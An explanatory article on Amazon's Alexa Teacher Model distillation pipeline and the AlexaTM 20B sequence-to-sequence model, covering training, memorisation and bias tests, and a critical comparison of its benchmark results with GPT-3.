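# The Alexa Teacher Model and AlexaTM 20B: Amazon's language model research before Amazon AGI

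## The Alexa Teacher Model: large encoders that train small ones

The Alexa Teacher Model, or AlexaTM, is Amazon's name for both a family of large language models that its Alexa AI group built for the Alexa voice assistant and the process of using them to train much smaller models. The group published two papers on this work in 2022. One, at the KDD data-mining conference, described encoders with up to 9.3 billion parameters and the small models Amazon derived from such encoders. The other presented AlexaTM 20B, a text-generating model with about 20 billion parameters that Amazon compared favourably with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. Both papers predate Amazon AGI, the organisation that Rohit Prasad led from 2023 to 2025.

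### Basic concepts

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The AlexaTM models are transformers, a type of network that computes a representation of each token using the tokens around it.

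Training usually has two steps. In pretraining, the model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, and the right answers come from the text itself. For example, in the keynote *Scaling multilingual virtual assistants to 1,000 languages*, FitzGerald, the first author of the KDD paper, describes a model that has to fill the gap in "for … out loud" with "crying". In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples that people have labelled for one task.

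An encoder reads an input, and every position in it can use the words on both sides. *BERT* (2018), the Google paper that popularised this kind of model, trained its encoder to predict masked words because doing so requires context from both sides. An encoder doesn't write text, but developers can make it classify requests by adding a small output layer. A decoder writes text one token at a time, and each token depends only on what precedes it. Sequence-to-sequence models combine an encoder and a decoder, while decoder-only models such as GPT-3 process the prompt and answer in a single left-to-right stack.

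Large decoders made it possible to skip fine-tuning for some tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls this in-context learning. The prompt contains an instruction or some worked examples, and the model's weights don't change. The setting is zero-shot with no examples in the prompt, one-shot with one, and few-shot with several (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3). In multilingual research, "zero-shot" can also mean that a model has been fine-tuned on a task, but without labelled examples in the language it is then used on. For example, a developer pretrains a model on English, French and Japanese, fine-tunes it to classify requests with English labels only, and then runs it on French. The KDD paper uses the term in this cross-lingual sense.

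### What Alexa needed from a language model

A voice assistant is a chain of components. As FitzGerald describes it, speech recognition turns audio into text, a language-understanding component works out what the user wants, a central service routes the command, and a text-to-speech model speaks the reply. The AlexaTM encoders served the language-understanding component. *Alexa Teacher Model* (FitzGerald, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates that component's job with the request "can you call mom". It has to recognise that the user wants to make a call (intent classification) and enter "mom" as the contact name (slot filling).

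Handling that request does not require billions of parameters, and the live system could not have run a model that large because the component had to answer within strict limits on delay and memory. It also had to serve several languages. Amazon already had large labelled datasets, which made it harder for the researchers to gain from pretraining, since pretraining adds less when a team has more labelled data.

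The input also differed from the text on which most public models train. Speech systems commonly convert writing into a "spoken form", so that "Can you set an alarm for 7:30AM?" becomes "can you set an alarm for seven thirty a. m." XLM-R Base, a public multilingual encoder, scored 85.2% on the English part of a written reasoning benchmark, but 83.4% when FitzGerald and colleagues put the same test into spoken form. They found that such drops were larger in small models, which production systems use.

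### The pipeline, step by step

The pipeline starts with a large encoder, the teacher, and ends with a small one, the student. The team pretrained teachers of 700 million, 2.3 billion and 9.3 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, which stores a vector for each vocabulary item. In this first stage, it used public text in 12 languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Marathi, Portuguese, Spanish, Tamil and Telugu. It converted 70% of the text to spoken form and left the rest as written. The training task was masked-word prediction on 15% of the tokens.

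Public text is very unevenly spread across languages, and a model that saw it in natural proportions would get little practice in Marathi or Telugu. The team therefore sampled by a standard rule:

qᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σⱼ pⱼ^α

Here pᵢ is language i's share of the available data and qᵢ is its share in training. At α = 1 the proportions stay the same, and at α = 0 every language gets an equal share. The team chose α = 0.5, which means taking the square root of each share and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For two languages with 90% and 10% of the data, the square roots are about 0.949 and 0.316. Dividing each by their sum, 1.265, gives training shares of 75% and 25%.

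The exponent is a compromise between small and large languages. *mT5* (2020), which presents a Google model for over 100 languages, used the same rule with α = 0.3. That would shift the 90/10 pair to about 66/34. It describes the choice as zero-sum because a model may overfit small languages that it sees too often and underfit large ones that it sees too little. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which covers the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, found the same tension. Stronger levelling improved perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) from 3.55 to 3.22 for a low-resource language but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 for one high-resource language, and the developers decided against the method. Amazon had more reason to accept this trade-off because it had one assistant to offer in many languages.

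The second stage continued the same masked-word training on anonymised text of real Alexa requests, which are short and often ungrammatical. To keep popular requests from dominating the dataset, the team reduced each request's count to its square root, so a sentence that occurred 100 times was kept 10 times. It also dropped requests of fewer than five tokens. It then mixed one part public text with two parts Alexa text so that the model would keep its general knowledge of language. The resulting dataset had about 50 million examples.

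The team then used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Ordinary training gives the student only the correct word for the gap in "for … out loud". With distillation, the student also sees the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, perhaps 90% for "crying" and a few per cent for "laughing", and so gets more information about which words could plausibly fit. A very small student learns poorly from a very large teacher, so the team put a model of 170 million parameters between them. This model learned first from the first-stage teacher and then from the second-stage teacher. Its training objective gave equal weight to its error in predicting the masked word and its departure from the teacher's probabilities.

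The team trained the intermediate model further on Alexa text without a teacher, then used it to teach the final student, which has 17 million parameters. During this distillation, the student also had to match the teacher's internal representations, and its four layers were paired with four spaced-out layers of the teacher's sixteen. Finally, the team fine-tuned the student on labelled requests.

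### What the tests found

The first-stage teachers performed comparably to public models of similar size. The team fine-tuned them in English and tested them in other languages on XNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The 9.3-billion-parameter encoder averaged 84.7% outside English, against 84.6% for the largest XLM-R and 86% for the largest mT5. Training mostly on spoken-form text evidently did little harm to performance on written text. Distilling the 2.3-billion-parameter teacher to 170 million parameters reduced the average from 82.6% to 79.5%.

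To measure the effect of training on Alexa's own data, FitzGerald and colleagues used labelled requests in seven languages from three Alexa domains, with 80,000 to 90,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples per domain. They averaged three runs of each model. The table shows the change in error rate relative to the 2.3-billion-parameter teacher trained only on public text. In the "frozen" columns, the encoder stayed fixed and only the output layers were trained, which is a harder test of what the encoder had already learned.

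| Model after second-stage training | Intent errors | Slot errors | Intent errors, frozen | Slot errors, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B teacher | −3.86% | −7.01% | −6.47% | −10.31% |
| 170M intermediate | −2.88% | −7.69% | −15.75% | −7.29% |
| 17M student | +10.95% | +11.51% | +10.74% | +4.11% |

In the middle row, a model with about a thirteenth of the public-data teacher's parameters beat that teacher because both it and its own teacher had been trained on Alexa requests. The 17-million-parameter student did not beat the public-data teacher, which is some 135 times its size. Its errors were 10.95% and 11.51% higher, and in one domain its slot errors were 27% higher.

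The student looked better when the team fine-tuned on the assistant's full training sets and counted a request as correct only if the intent and every slot were right. Across seven locales (combinations of language and region), it made 4.23% fewer errors than XLM-R Base, which has five times as many parameters. The 170-million-parameter model made 4.82% fewer, so most of the gap between the two AlexaTM models had closed. Plentiful labelled data probably explains part of this, since the team noted that such data reduces the value of pretraining, but the baseline and the error measure also changed.

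Two experiments then tested 17-million-parameter students on an experimentation platform for the whole assistant, each in one locale. An automatic measure estimated user dissatisfaction from people's responses and whether the system had carried out the task. In A/B tests, which compare separate groups of users at the same time, dissatisfaction fell by 3.74% in the first locale and 4.91% in the second. For requests outside the 500 most common, it fell by 10.3% and 7.50%. Before-and-after comparisons on the same users showed larger improvements of 14.9% and 7.2%, but the team trusts these less because other parts of the platform may have changed meanwhile.

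The team also computed an offline score, the semantic error rate:

SemER = (deletions + insertions + substitutions) / (correct slots + deletions + substitutions)

The intent counts as a slot. If a model given "can you call mom" identifies the call but misses the contact name, it has one correct item and one deletion, for an error rate of 50%. The error rate fell by 15.6% in the first locale but by only 2.98% in the second, where dissatisfaction fell more, so offline accuracy was a poor guide to how much users would notice.

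### How far the results carry

Amazon published only relative changes, so outsiders cannot tell how large the absolute improvement was. A 3.74% reduction would take a dissatisfaction rate of 10% to about 9.6%, or a rate of 2% to about 1.9%. Amazon also gave no group sizes or confidence intervals for the A/B figures.

The baselines were also weak. Each was a 5-million-parameter encoder for a single language, distilled from an 85-million-parameter teacher, and both teacher and student had trained on Wikipedia text in that language. The AlexaTM students were more than three times as large. FitzGerald and colleagues raised this objection and tested it by building models of 5 million and 17 million parameters with everything else equal. The larger size improved the offline error rate by just 0.25% to 0.38% across two languages, so student size is not the main explanation for the difference in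 offline accuracy.

It does not separate the effects of the other differences. The AlexaTM students came from a larger teacher and had exposure to a wider range of public text and to real Alexa requests, while the baselines had none of these advantages before fine-tuning. No experiment gave an 85-million-parameter teacher the same Alexa text and then compared the students. The A/B tests therefore support the pipeline as a whole, but they are weak evidence that the teacher's billions of parameters caused the improvement. The table above suggests that much of it came from the in-house data.

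FitzGerald and colleagues list among their contributions a student 0.2% as large as its teacher, with 17 million parameters to the teacher's 9.3 billion. The student in the system tests, however, was trained from smaller models. Its 170-million-parameter teacher learned from a 700-million-parameter model, then from the 2.3-billion-parameter model after its first stage of training, and finally from the same model after its second. The student is about 0.7% of the size of the largest model in that sequence. Results for the 9.3-billion-parameter encoder are given only after first-stage training, on public benchmarks and word-prediction tests. Amazon Science's *20B-parameter Alexa model sets new marks in few-shot learning* credits "10-billion- and two-billion-parameter" models together with improving Alexa's accuracy, but of the two, only the smaller was used to train the models tested on users.

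A companion study, *Knowledge Distillation Transfer Sets and their Impact on Downstream NLU Tasks* (Peris, Gojayev and colleagues, 2022), examined which text to use when distilling a student model. A teacher trained only on general web text makes reliable predictions on that kind of text, but noisier ones on the assistant requests that the student will have to process. The researchers distilled 17-million-parameter students from such a teacher, which had 170 million parameters, using general text alone, requests alone, or a 70/30 mixture of the two. They tested the students in German, French, Italian and Spanish on 26 domains.

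Using requests alone worked best, raising the score for identifying a request's domain by 0.47% to 0.55% compared with general text, and by 1% or slightly more on rare requests. Adapting the teacher to the requests first brought the overall gain to between 0.69% and 0.79%. Distillation also beat pretraining a model of the same small size directly, so the teacher did contribute something. These improvements were small, on what was presumably a high base, but they were consistent across the four languages and agree with the second-stage results. Amazon continued this work in *Distill-quantize-tune* (2023), which combined a large teacher with numerical compression to produce a multilingual model for very constrained devices that was 99.2% smaller than its teacher.

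### Teaching by writing examples

"Teacher" acquired a second meaning in Amazon's research. Amazon Science's *Using large language models (LLMs) to synthesize training data* describes "teaching via data", in which a large model writes labelled examples and a small model is fine-tuned on them. The student needs only the teacher's text, so it can be any model, whereas distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities and sometimes its internal layers.

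The main example is LINGUIST, a method that Rosenbaum, Soltan and colleagues (2022) developed for adding new functions to an assistant when few or no labelled requests exist. An encoder cannot write requests, so they used AlexaTM 5B, a sequence-to-sequence model with 5 billion parameters. Its encoder began as a copy of the 2.3-billion-parameter Alexa teacher and was frozen for the first half of pretraining. AlexaTM 20B later reused a large Alexa encoder too.

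The researchers fine-tuned AlexaTM 5B on structured prompts that give the output language, the intent, the slots to include and up to ten sample requests. A developer who wants weather requests can set the city to "Dallas" and put an asterisk for the day, and the model writes sentences about Dallas and fills in the days. It labels each slot as it writes. Older methods such as back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back, need a separate, error-prone step to label the slots.

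On SNIPS, an English benchmark with seven intents, Rosenbaum and colleagues cut one intent at a time down to ten examples and tried to make up the loss with data generated by LINGUIST. The generator had never trained on that intent. A classifier trained on repeated copies of the ten examples recognised 88.2% of requests with that intent, compared with 92.0% using LINGUIST's data and 99.2% using the full original data. The corresponding scores on slots were 77.7, 82.3 and 96.6. The two strongest rival methods scored about 90% on intents and also used AlexaTM 5B, so LINGUIST's lead over them comes from its method, not from a larger generator.

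Results across languages were less even. On mATIS++, a set of travel requests, the researchers had labelled data only in English and generated data for six other languages. The average slot score in those six languages was 83.98, up from 79.84 for the best earlier system, which used machine translation. Scores rose by more than seven points in Japanese but fell by more than four in German and about two in Hindi. In a test on Amazon's own data, LINGUIST reduced the semantic error rate by between 7.9% and 25.2%, depending on the language. The baseline in that test used only small generators, the larger with 91 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the method from that of a much bigger model.

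Generating training data has since become its own research field. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăș, Dioșan and Tomescu, 2025) surveys this work for both text and code. Amazon's next teacher of this kind was AlexaTM 20B. Amazon Science reports that, given a few samples in the prompt, the model could write labelled examples for more complex requests, such as a pizza order with several toppings and exclusions, without the fine-tuning that LINGUIST had required.

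## AlexaTM 20B: how the model was built and trained

AlexaTM 20B could write labelled examples because it has a decoder as well as an encoder, whereas the earlier teacher models were only encoders. Soltan, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented it in *AlexaTM 20B* in August 2022. They attached a new decoder to an existing Alexa encoder and trained the combined model both to repair text and to continue it, so that it could learn tasks from a prompt.

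### Architecture and parameter count

The encoder has 46 layers and the decoder has 32. Each layer contains attention, which combines a token's vector with those of other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each vector separately. The length of each token's vector, called the model's width, is d = 4,096, and most of the parameters are in matrices whose size depends on d.

An attention block has four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward network expands each vector to four times its length and compresses it again, which takes another 8d². An encoder layer therefore has about 12d² parameters, or 201 million. A decoder layer has about 16d², or 268 million, because it needs an extra attention block to read the encoder's output.

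The vocabulary has 150,000 entries, and the model stores three vectors for each: one for the encoder's input, one for the decoder's input, and one for turning the decoder's output into probabilities. Many models share one table for all three, but Soltan and colleagues kept the tables separate.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 46 × 12 × 4,096² | 9.26 billion |
| Decoder layers | 32 × 16 × 4,096² | 8.59 billion |
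| Embedding tables | 3 × 150,000 × 4,096 | 1.84 billion |
| Total | | 19.69 billion |

The published total is 19.75 billion parameters. The small remainder presumably consists of position vectors, minor components and some vocabulary entries the team added by hand.

The encoder figure matches the 9.3-billion-parameter teacher from the KDD paper. The team initialized the encoder with that teacher's weights, so nearly half of AlexaTM 20B came from the earlier model. Including its embedding table, the teacher has 9.9 billion parameters, which is why Amazon also calls it a 10-billion-parameter model. The team also copied this table into the decoder's two tables, so only the decoder's layers had to be trained from scratch.

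The team froze the encoder for about the first 100,000 of 500,000 training updates while the decoder learned to use its output, then trained the whole model together. Starting from an already trained encoder saved time, and freezing it avoided computing changes to its 9.3 billion parameters during the early updates.

### Two training tasks

Training was 80% denoising and 20% causal language modelling (CLM). This 20-word sentence can illustrate both, if each word counts as one token: "The ferry to the island leaves at nine every morning from the old harbour and returns to town before sunset."

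For denoising, the team dropped 15% of the tokens, in spans that averaged three tokens. For example, the original text might be "The ferry to the island leaves at nine every morning from the old harbour and returns to town before sunset." If "at nine every" is dropped, the encoder receives a sentence that reads "leaves morning from the old harbour", and the decoder must reproduce the complete original. No symbol marks the gap, so the model has to work out where words are missing as well as what they were.

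Most denoising models mark gaps in the input with a mask symbol. Soltan and colleagues left it out partly because mask symbols would never appear in real use. The model also inherited an encoder that had been pretrained entirely on filling in marked gaps. If the gaps had been marked, the encoder could have solved most of the problem itself, leaving the decoder little to learn.

In CLM, the encoder receives the beginning of a document and the decoder writes the rest. The team cut each document at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through, so that the model trained on both short and long inputs. For example, with a cut at 40%, the encoder might receive "The ferry to the island leaves at nine", and the decoder would have to produce "every morning from the old harbour and returns to town before sunset." A special marker at the start of the input distinguishes this task from denoising.

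Developers can train either an encoder-decoder or a decoder-only model on either denoising or causal language modeling (CLM), though people often associate denoising with the first and CLM with the second. *What happened to BERT & T5*, an essay on training objectives, explains that denoising is mostly a way of rearranging the data into inputs and targets, so it doesn't depend on the architecture.

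### Learning from a prompt

AlexaTM 20B needed the CLM task because a few-shot prompt requires the model to continue a text. The prompt might contain three articles, each followed by a summary, and then a fourth article for the model to summarize. A model trained only on denoising has never continued a text in this way. It has learned to reproduce its input with a few missing words restored, so it will tend to copy the prompt or add a short fragment. Soltan and colleagues therefore describe denoising-only models as unsuitable for in-context learning, and they found that AlexaTM 20B's own denoising mode generated text best when only a few tokens were missing.

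This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly. The team didn't train a version of AlexaTM 20B on denoising alone or try proportions other than 80/20, so it's still unclear how much CLM training a model needs.

Denoising mode is still useful for choosing between fixed answers. The team inserted each candidate answer into the decoder's text, measured how well the model predicted that text, and chose the candidate with the lowest error. In many of the tests, the team used whichever mode had done better on validation data.

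The separate encoder also allows more worked examples in a prompt. The model was trained on sequences of about 1,024 tokens, which a few news articles would fill. Fusion-in-Decoder, which Izacard and Grave had proposed for answering questions from many retrieved passages, avoids this limit by running the encoder on each example separately. The decoder then attends to all the encoded examples at once as it generates text. This also takes less computation than one long prompt, because the computation for attention within the encoder grows with the square of the input's length. Encoding 32 examples of equal length separately takes one thirty-second of the attention computation needed to encode them as a single input.

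The drawback is that the encoder cannot compare one example with another. Results on two tasks that turn structured data into sentences suggest this matters. Both tasks were scored with ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences a text shares with a reference. On restaurant descriptions, AlexaTM 20B scored 21.25 with one example, 28.8 with five in an ordinary prompt, and 34.25 with 32 encoded separately. On WebNLG, which uses facts from a knowledge base, the corresponding scores were 20.0, 27.61 and 26.16, so 32 examples encoded separately did slightly worse than five in an ordinary prompt.

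### Data and computing power

The training text came from Wikipedia and mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages. It covered the same 12 languages as the earlier teachers' public data, and the team again balanced the languages and favoured spoken-form text. The team repeated Wikipedia ten times because of its higher quality, but it still made up 9% of the prepared set, with 119 billion tokens compared with 1.2 trillion from mC4. Amazon Science states that the experiments used only public data, so the model did not train on customers' requests.

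The team removed text that shared any 13-word sequence with certain benchmarks. These included SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two English test suites, but not the summarisation and translation sets on which Amazon based its strongest claims.

Each of the 500,000 updates used about 2 million tokens, for a total of 1 trillion. That is about 50 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens. Soltan and colleagues were following a 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size.

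Training took 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100 GPUs. A model of this size does not fit in one GPU's memory during training, since the optimiser needs several extra numbers for every parameter. So the team used ZeRO Stage 3, a method in Microsoft's DeepSpeed software that divides the parameters and these extra numbers among the GPUs. Each GPU fetches the pieces it needs from the others and then releases them.

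All this fetching can leave processors idle. Amazon Web Services' *Making DeepSpeed ZeRO run efficiently on more-affordable hardware* reports that communication dominated training time when its engineers first ran Stage 3 on Amazon's cloud network, which has less bandwidth than the specialised network Microsoft had used. They overlapped communication with computation, decided in advance which parameters to fetch, and grouped small transfers into larger ones. With these changes, AlexaTM 20B's training reached up to 154 teraFLOPS per GPU, or 154 trillion operations a second. That gives an upper limit on the computation in the whole run:

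128 GPUs × 120 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.54 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ operations

The real figure must be lower, because 154 teraFLOPS was a peak and no cluster runs for four months without interruption. A common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

Soltan and colleagues estimate AlexaTM 20B's emissions at 98.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 552.1 tonnes for GPT-3. They write that their estimate includes development, tuning and restarts. But it is based on 15,360 GPU-days, exactly 128 GPUs for 120 days, so either the 120 days already include that extra work or the estimate omits it. Emissions are a poor measure of computation because they also depend on the chips and the electricity supply. Google's PaLM, for example, used 23 times as many processor-days as AlexaTM 20B but emitted less than three times as much.

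### Memorisation

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which can expose personal information or copyrighted text. To measure this, Soltan and colleagues took passages from the English Wikipedia data, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and had the model continue the remaining text in CLM mode. They counted a passage as memorised only if all 50 tokens matched. The model reproduced about 2% of passages that occurred twice in the data and about 16% of those that occurred 50 times.

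The increase with repetition agrees with earlier research, but the result for prompt length does not. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-style models reproduce more memorised text when given longer prompts. A 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of test passages with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. In the AlexaTM 20B paper's detailed analysis, memorisation stayed level in CLM mode and fell slightly in denoising mode as the context grew, although the paper's introduction reports a slight fall in both. Soltan and colleagues suggest that denoising may disrupt the memorisation of long contexts.

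The two experiments differ too much to support that explanation. Carlini and colleagues deliberately included passages that occurred hundreds of times, whereas the Amazon test of prompt length used only passages that occurred fewer than three times. The model had memorised few of these, so a longer prompt could reveal little memorisation. A later study is also evidence against the explanation. *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined memorisation in 95 languages and found that longer prompts generally increased it in every type of model tested, including mT5, which is itself a multilingual denoising model.

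The denoising half of the Amazon test is also weak because it counted restoring a single token, removed from the middle of a passage, as memorisation. A model can often guess one missing word from its neighbours. Carlini and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by running their test on GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a similarly sized model trained on them. Soltan and colleagues used no such control. They also knew of no earlier work on memorisation under denoising, though the revised version of Carlini and colleagues' paper covers T5, a Google denoising model, and finds roughly a tenth as much memorisation as in GPT-style models.

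The team tested for memorisation on English Wikipedia but not on mC4, which supplied 91% of the training data and is more likely to contain personal details. It also did not test the other 11 languages. Luo and colleagues found that, among similar languages, those with less training text tend to show more memorisation, so the English result may understate the risk for a language such as Marathi, which is closely related to Hindi.

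### Bias and toxicity

The team tested for gender bias with Winogender, a set of English sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people. In one example, a customer orders a cake from a baker "even though she had bad reviews online", and the model must choose whom "she" means. With no worked examples, AlexaTM 20B answered 82.63% correctly in denoising mode and 73.89% in CLM mode, compared with 95.9% for people. Soltan and colleagues reported the denoising figure as the best zero-shot result at the time.

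Overall accuracy depends on both how well the model reads sentences and how free it is from bias, so the breakdown is more informative. Each sentence has versions with "he", "she" and "they". Soltan and colleagues use US employment statistics to separate cases where the pronoun fits the occupational stereotype from cases where it does not. Swapping "he" and "she" moves a sentence from one group to the other, so regrouping their figures by sentence isolates the effect of the pronoun.

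| Stereotypical pronoun | Pronoun in the sentence | Denoising accuracy | CLM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | he | 86.7% | 84.2% |
| he | she | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| she | she | 94.2% | 75.0% |
| she | he | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| either | they | 77.9% | 68.8% |

Replacing "she" with "he" in stereotypically female roles lowered accuracy by 22.5 percentage points in denoising mode and 17.5 in CLM mode, while replacing "he" with "she" in stereotypically male roles did not lower it. The model evidently had particular trouble with men in roles that it associated with women. CLM mode, which developers would normally use to generate text from a prompt, was also less accurate overall than denoising mode.

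The team then had the model complete sentences about social groups, 80 times per prompt, and listed the most common descriptive words. The list for Black people included "lazy", "stupid", "dirty" and "dumb", alongside "nice", "good" and "kind". The list for Asian people included "hardworking", the list for "he" included "intelligent" and "confident", and the list for "she" began with "beautiful". Soltan and colleagues acknowledge bias against Black people but report no evidence of bias against any religion. The lists for religions could hardly have revealed any because they consist largely of labels, and the only words for Islam were "Muslim" and "Arab".

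To test for toxic language, the team gave the model 10,000 prompts from a public collection, generated 25 continuations of each, and scored the first full sentence of each continuation with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations. The model's text was less toxic than the human-written originals after mild prompts, but more toxic after highly toxic ones.

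These bias and toxicity tests used English prompts, although Amazon built the model to work in 12 languages and promoted it for translation. The tests would not detect bias introduced in translation, such as choosing "he" for a doctor when the source language does not specify gender. They also did not check for stereotypes in the labelled requests that the model might write to train other systems, which could then learn those stereotypes. Soltan and colleagues advise users to run a full bias analysis for their own task before using the model.

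## Did AlexaTM 20B outperform GPT-3?

Amazon's case for AlexaTM 20B is based on its encoder, which reads a prompt in both directions. If a decoder-only model such as GPT-3 loses something by reading only from left to right, a smaller sequence-to-sequence model should be able to match it, especially on long inputs. Soltan and colleagues, who called sequence-to-sequence models "a powerful alternative to decoder-only models", reported results that fit this prediction. AlexaTM 20B has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3 but scored higher on the English benchmarks SuperGLUE and SQuADv2. It also outscored PaLM, a Google decoder-only model with 540 billion parameters, on most summarisation tests, and it set records in translation.

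GPT-3 and AlexaTM 20B differ less in training computation than in size. Brown and colleagues calculate that GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, roughly 2.6 times the rule-of-thumb estimate for AlexaTM 20B. They halve such estimates for sequence-to-sequence models because each token passes through only the encoder or the decoder. Halving the estimate for AlexaTM 20B would raise the ratio to about five, but most of the text in its denoising task passes through both.

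### English understanding

The strongest evidence for Amazon's claim comes from SQuADv2, a set of questions about short passages, including some that the passages do not answer. Its main score, F1, measures how much the words of a model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. With no worked examples, AlexaTM 20B scored 74.3 and GPT-3 scored 59.5. The gap was smaller for exact matches, 59.7% to 52.6%. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked examples, it reached an F1 of 69.8, still below AlexaTM 20B's score without any.

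SuperGLUE combines eight tasks. The table shows zero-shot scores on the validation questions. Each score is the percentage of correct answers, except for MultiRC, which uses an F1 score.

| Task | What the model must do | Questions | AlexaTM 20B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 3,270 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| CB | Judge whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 56 | 67.9 | 46.4 |
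| RTE | Judge whether one text implies another | 277 | 68.6 | 63.5 |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a news item with the right name | 10,000 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| WSC | Work out whom or what a pronoun refers to | 104 | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 638 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 100 | 78.0 | 91.0 |
| MultiRC | Judge proposed answers to questions about a passage | 953 | 59.6 | 72.9 |
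| **Average** | | | **69.2** | **61.2** |
| Average without WiC | | | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| Average without WiC and CB | | | 72.0 | 73.9 |

GPT-3's average includes a zero on WiC, where guessing would get about half the questions right. That task accounts for 6.7 points of AlexaTM 20B's 8-point lead. Brown and colleagues report a zero for every size of GPT-3 but give no cause. In their sample prompt, the model has to write "yes" or "no" itself. A model that did so would almost never get all 638 questions wrong, so GPT-3 was probably writing something else. But even with 32 examples, and after Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, GPT-3 scored only 49.4% on the test set. AlexaTM 20B's 53.3% is not much better than guessing either.

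Without WiC, AlexaTM 20B leads by only 1.5 points, and that lead depends on CB, a task with 56 questions that counts as much as ReCoRD with its 10,000. AlexaTM 20B got 38 of the 56 right and GPT-3 got 26. Leaving out CB as well puts GPT-3 ahead, but leaving out COPA, another small task, instead of CB widens AlexaTM 20B's lead to 3.9 points (70.4 to 66.5). These exclusions test how stable the average is. They don't give a fairer ranking, because the result depends on which small task is dropped. Since a difference of 12 questions can change which model leads, the average doesn't show that either model understood English better.

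The prompts also differed. Soltan and colleagues found that AlexaTM 20B was more likely to answer in the right format if they added "dummy" questions with answers. Their WiC prompt, for example, begins with a question about whether "life is beautiful" and "sky is blue" are in the same language, followed by the answer "yes". This gives the model an example of an answer, which GPT-3 seems to have lacked, but no help with word meanings. Amazon used dummy questions for SQuADv2 and for six of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. GPT-3 scored higher on the other two, ReCoRD and COPA, where both models only had to choose between given answers.

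### Learning from examples

Amazon presented AlexaTM 20B as a few-shot learner, but its SuperGLUE and SQuADv2 prompts contained no examples of the actual tasks, and Soltan and colleagues give no few-shot SuperGLUE scores for it. Brown and colleagues had already reported that GPT-3, with 32 examples per task, averaged 73.2 on SuperGLUE's validation questions and 71.8 on its test set, both above AlexaTM 20B's 69.2. These averages understate the difference because OpenAI included a second measure for three of the tasks, and on two of them GPT-3 scored much lower on the second measure than on the first. Calculated Amazon's way, GPT-3's validation average is about 72 with one example and 77 with 32.

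The few-shot comparison between AlexaTM 20B and GPT-3 is on translation. AlexaTM 20B received 32 examples, which its encoder processed separately, and GPT-3 received 64. BLEU scores measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. OpenAI scored GPT-3 with two versions of BLEU, and the table gives both.

| Direction | AlexaTM 20B | GPT-3, as Amazon cited it | GPT-3, other BLEU version | PaLM 540B |
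|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 41.0 | 40.6 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| English to German | 35.2 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| French to English | 38.4 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| English to French | 38.8 | 32.6 | 39.9 | 44.0 |

On Amazon's cited figures, AlexaTM 20B scored higher than GPT-3 in three of the four translation directions with half as many examples. However, Soltan and colleagues do not specify which version of BLEU they used for their own model. If they used the other version, AlexaTM 20B scored higher only from English to German. Even on the cited figures, its large gains were in translating into German or French, and the two models were within a point of each other when translating into English. GPT-3 was trained mainly on English text, so this pattern suggests that AlexaTM 20B was better at German and French rather than better at learning from the examples.

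AlexaTM 20B's knowledge of languages is clearest on Flores-101, a translation benchmark. Soltan and colleagues tested the model on 11 of its 12 languages and mainly compared it with M2M-124, a 615-million-parameter model trained on human translations. Given a single example, AlexaTM 20B scored higher in 105 of the 110 translation directions. It scored 34.2 from English to Telugu, compared with 1.9 for M2M-124, and 21.8 from Arabic to Tamil, compared with 0.9. XGLM, a multilingual decoder-only model with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 8.5 from English to Tamil with 32 examples, while AlexaTM 20B scored 30.0 with one.

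These are large gains for languages with few human translations to train on, although the two models it was compared with were much smaller. Some translations failed completely, such as those from Japanese to Tamil and Telugu, which both scored 0.2. Giving the model four examples instead of one did not reliably help. The score from Marathi to Tamil rose from 15.7 to 20.7, but the score from Marathi to Japanese fell from 12.0 to 1.3.

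Outside translation, AlexaTM 20B's lead over XGLM was modest. In zero-shot tests of reasoning and paraphrase recognition, it scored higher in 14 of 17 combinations of task and language. On the paraphrase test, where guessing gets about half the questions right, it scored only 55% to 56%.

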